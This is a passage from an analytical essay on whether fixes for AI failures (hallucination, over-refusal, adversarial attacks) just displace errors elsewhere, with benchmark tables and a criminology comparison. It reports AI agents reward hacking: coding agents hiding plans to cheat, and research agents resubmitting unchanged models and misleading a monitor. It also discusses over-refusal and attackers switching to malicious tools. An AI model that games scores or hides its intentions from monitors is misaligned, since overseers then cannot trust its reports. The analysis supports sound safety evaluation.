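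Most tests in effect set the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, even guessing a stranger's birthday scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests may therefore teach it to guess, which is a form of adaptation. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would change this, so they want the popular tests to state a threshold and penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, already scores a wrong guess below an abstention.

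OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower, but its rate of right answers was only 2 points lower, so it abstained 51 points more often. The replacement fraction is 2/49, or 0.04, if only the lost right answers count as new failures, and 51/49, or 1.04, if every additional abstention counts. Under the proposed scoring rule, the newer model scores higher at any threshold above about 4%.

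These figures don't isolate the effect of abstaining. OpenAI lists o4-mini as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-mini, and the two may differ in which questions they can answer correctly as well as in how readily they answer. The newer model could have needlessly abstained on more than 2% of the questions if it also correctly answered some that the older model couldn't. Checking this would require a transition table showing how each model handled each question.

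The count of wrong answers can also be too high. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an exact-match grader may reject a valid answer missing from its list. If a model starts abstaining on such a question, the test records one fewer wrong answer, although the user has lost a correct one.

### Moving along a curve or improving it

Raising the confidence threshold a model must meet before answering reduces wrong answers but increases needless abstentions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which changing the reward for abstaining during training trades accuracy against wrong answers. A model that gets better at recognising what it knows can reduce both wrong answers and needless abstentions.

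*Know2Guess* (2026) tested models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline.

| Model | Declined when it should | Declined when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 93.9% | 3.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B did better than Qwen2.5-3B on both measures, which a change of threshold alone would not normally achieve. Qwen3.5-9B also needlessly declined far fewer questions than Qwen3-8B, but it failed to decline 7.5% of the questions it should have declined, while Qwen3-8B declined them all. These two models could have the same trade-off between the two errors and differ only in threshold. An evaluator could check by adjusting both models until they decline the same share of unanswerable questions, then comparing how often each declines needlessly.

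*PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist, and their hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones. Some of the apparent improvement in models with low hallucination rates may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on about 3%. Llama's additional abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers with no net loss of correct ones. Three other models declined about half the questions, which may have been too many, depending on how many they could have answered.

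A test with only unanswerable questions cannot distinguish the two kinds of change. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a set of 100 questions on which abstaining is always correct, so a model that never answered would get full marks.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A stricter refusal policy prevents some harmful replies but makes the model refuse some harmless requests (over-refusal). The replacement fraction for such a policy depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. In the invented figures below, the policy cuts compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 2% and raises refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 3%.

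| Requests | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: 1,000, half of them harmful | 50 → 10 | 5 → 15 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary use: 100,000, of which 100 are harmful | 10 → 2 | 999 → 2,997 | about 250 |

The policy looks beneficial on the test set and very harmful in ordinary use, although the model behaves identically in both. Neither result is enough to judge whether the policy is worthwhile, because one harmful reply could do much more damage than 250 unnecessary refusals. The evaluator has to publish the two rates separately, estimate the mix of real requests, and decide how to weigh the two kinds of failure.

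Published figures often cover only one type of error. *The Architecture of Errors* cites a training method, POROver, that raised the share of harmless requests a model did not refuse from 57.6% to 82.1%. This cut over-refusal by more than half, but the paper's summary gives no matching figure for harmful compliance. The results for Claude Code's check are more useful because they include both false alarms and missed dangers.

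A system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model, can have the opposite gap. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a set of difficult prompts, and the main measure is how often the model avoids producing disallowed content. A model that refused every prompt would score 100% on this measure.

OpenAI built that test around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. A newer model will tend to score better on these cases partly through regression to the mean, and the test leaves out requests that the older models handled well but the newer one might not. OpenAI also warns that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch. Comparing two models within one card is therefore safer than taking the older model's score from an older card, but it still covers only disallowed content.

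Evaluators can also confuse refusals with abstentions. *Know2Guess* tests the limits of a model's knowledge, but 67% of the outputs of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were policy refusals. An evaluator who counted these as "I don't know" would mistake a refusal problem for caution about facts.

### When training away one weakness worsens another

Image models provided early evidence that training against one kind of failure can make others more likely. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied models trained to withstand small changes that an attacker makes to an image to cause a mistake. Training against one type of change did not guarantee protection against other types, and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them. They proved that, in a simple statistical setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different types of change. They also found that models trained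 against several types at once were less robust to each type than models trained against that type alone. Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter soon improved on these results by training against the worst combination of attacks, but their model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images on a standard test.

In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found a similar problem with shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in training images. For example, a model might recognise a type of car by the background or by an object beside it. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues could increase reliance on the other. The team also presented a method that reduced reliance on several shortcuts without this effect.

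The most extensive recent evidence on language models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for small open models. In each run, the agents tried to fix one of ten failures, such as deception, hallucination or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They read earlier research, wrote a training program, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

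Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the new method closed. They combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a fix that stops one form of a failure but leaves another untouched gets no credit. For example, they tested jailbreaks using three ways of disguising a harmful request. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two of them and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a score of zero.

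The top method for each of the ten failures also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly persisted in Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for only one benchmark did not generalise this way.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient. If the original model answered 70% of 500 questions correctly, accuracy would have to fall by about eight percentage points before the two intervals separated. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's wording, "largely preserving", is closer to what the test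 can show.

Some attempts did have side effects. Chen and colleagues also implemented 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This shows that a plausible fix can easily fail on one of the target benchmarks or damage something else. It doesn't fairly compare humans with agents, because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored methods.

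The main experiments did not test whether fixing one failure worsened the other nine. A method that reduced sycophancy but increased hallucination could have passed every check. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate a replacement fraction, even though they show large reductions in the target failures.

Chen and colleagues recognise this risk, citing evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. In a further experiment, they therefore scored all ten failures together. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, increased over-refusal, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

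In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one that passed the checks used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on the combined audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It is therefore possible to improve a model overall without a detectable rise in the other measured failures, at least when someone checks for them and discards the methods that cause harm.

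Increases too small to be statistically significant could still have passed. Choosing the best of more than 50 solutions also favours those that did well on the checks by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and they did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training. Results can also depend on when a model is tested. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which training a model on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

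### Closing one route to an unearned reward

Some training fixes try to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied coding agents whose written reasoning often revealed plans to cheat on tests. When the researchers trained too strongly against such reasoning, the agents learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. A company that counted only the plans to cheat in the written reasoning would have thought the fix worked much better than it did.

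The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments could also cheat. An automatic monitor checked their code and blocked methods that copied a stronger model, used benchmark data or relied on a larger model to generate training data. A later review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%.

Of these 39, 26 resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, a tactic the monitor's three rules did not cover. Ten imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some did more than one of these. Only the repeated submissions succeeded, and just one of them reached the top three for its failure.

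Agents may have turned to repeated submissions because the monitor had blocked better methods. But Chen and colleagues did not run the same agents without the monitor, so nobody knows how many would have resubmitted anyway. They also counted only the cheating that a second monitor detected.

### Whether a fix affects only its target

*The Architecture of Errors* is more optimistic about targeted fixes. It collects 28 published results as evidence that each fix acts on its own class of errors. This could mean that a fix improves only its target class, or that it does not make other classes worse. The evidence is much stronger for the first.

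One study found that showing a model the results of running its code helped it fix syntax and reference errors but not logic errors. Some fixes reduce related kinds of error. For instance, letting a model run Python also reduces its mistakes in unit conversion, counting and dates. Neither finding rules out an increase in other kinds of failure.

The paper's main evidence is the kind of error that remains after a fix. In one result, having a model write a program for each school maths problem cut calculation errors from 30% of failures to none. Of the failures that remained, 62% were errors of reasoning and 36% were misunderstandings. Those shares do not show how many failures there were. Out of every 100 original failures, 70 had other causes, so the result is compatible with any of these outcomes:

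| Failures left, per 100 before | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0 |
| 85 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 |

Results for a related method, PAL, put an upper limit on the replacement fraction, which is the share of removed failures that other errors replace. PAL raised success on a set of harder maths problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, so failures fell from 79.9% to 38.5%. If arithmetic had caused all the original failures, the replacement fraction would be at most 38.5/79.9, or 0.48. If arithmetic had caused fewer of them, the fraction would be lower.

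The paper says that seven of the 28 fixes eliminate a class of errors by design, although its own table shows that one of them, a check for syntax errors, leaves 0.01%. Most of the seven force a model's output into a valid format. This can let mistakes in the content through, because replies that a program would have rejected as unreadable are now accepted. Suppose 60 of 100 replies used to be unreadable and 10% of readable replies contain a wrong value. Making every reply readable raises the number of accepted wrong values from 4 to 10. The replacement fraction is the 6 additional wrong values divided by the 60 format failures removed, or 0.1, even though the model is no worse at choosing values.

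Some of the other results do not measure the target class. The paper lists about 14 results as cutting a named class of errors by 80% to 100%, but one of them is a rise in an agent's success at computer tasks from 5% to 27%. That rise reduces all failures by only 23% and does not show how many of them belonged to the target class.

The paper also acknowledges that nobody has tested its framework on agents' work, and that fixes can interfere with each other when they share a prompt. Tank and Nama's results give reason for caution, because many tasks newly failed when agents used their skills, which are added instructions. A calculator or format check that works outside the model has fewer ways to disturb other behaviour than new instructions or retraining, so side effects probably differ between these kinds of fix, but the 28 results do not measure that difference.

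### Attackers who switch methods

Blocking a method of attack works only if attackers do not find an equally good alternative. Criminologists have studied this problem for decades and use the term displacement when crime moves to another place, time, target, method or type of offence after a preventive measure. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefit, occurs when crime also falls outside the area or activity that the measure was meant to protect.

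Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. Many tested for several kinds of displacement. The table's figures come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

| What could have shifted | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion of benefit seen |
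|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of examinations in which reviewers found evidence consistent with displacement, whatever its size, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. The figure for a change of method, which is closest to attackers changing tactics, is based on only 11 cases.

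The size of the displacement matters more for the replacement fraction. In 13 of the studies, the reviewers could compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime that the measure prevented. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the amount of crime prevented, so the fraction was below 1. An earlier review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in only three. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues likewise concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefit was more likely (*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, 2011).

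These studies can miss some displacement. Offenders may move to a jurisdiction that shares no data, or to crimes such as online fraud that are harder to detect. Attackers on AI systems can likewise switch to another company's model or use a method that the first company does not log.

Criminologists say displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how many suitable opportunities remain. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Career criminals are more likely to learn a new method, but that takes time, and crime falls in the meantime.

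Attackers on software may switch methods more readily because they do not have to travel, can copy what others have published, and can automate their attempts. Suitable alternatives may also be available. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted injected instructions, but malicious tools and packages often caused harm. An attacker still has to persuade someone to install such a tool, so fewer attackers may be able to use that route.

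A simple calculation shows why cheap attempts matter. Suppose a defence completely blocks one method. Let d be the share of attackers who switch, n the number of attempts they make with the new method for each attempt they used to make, and q the new method's success rate divided by the old one's. Then

replacement fraction = d × n × q.

| Attackers who switch | Attempts for each old one | Relative success rate | Replacement fraction |
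|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the last row, the new method has half the success rate of the old one, but attackers try four times as often, so successful attacks double. In that case, limiting repeated attempts could prevent more harm than blocking a second method.

Tests with hired attackers can show whether another method works, which helps to estimate q. They are a poor guide to d, because a tester paid to defeat a defence resembles the most determined offenders and will keep looking for alternatives. Estimating how often real attackers switch requires records of actual use.

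Studies of policing measure displacement by also counting crimes in the streets around the protected area. Similarly, a company could record attempts and successes for every known attack method before and after it blocks one, along with the number of accounts involved. It would also need data from other companies, because it can't tell from its own records whether attackers have given up or moved to a competitor's model.
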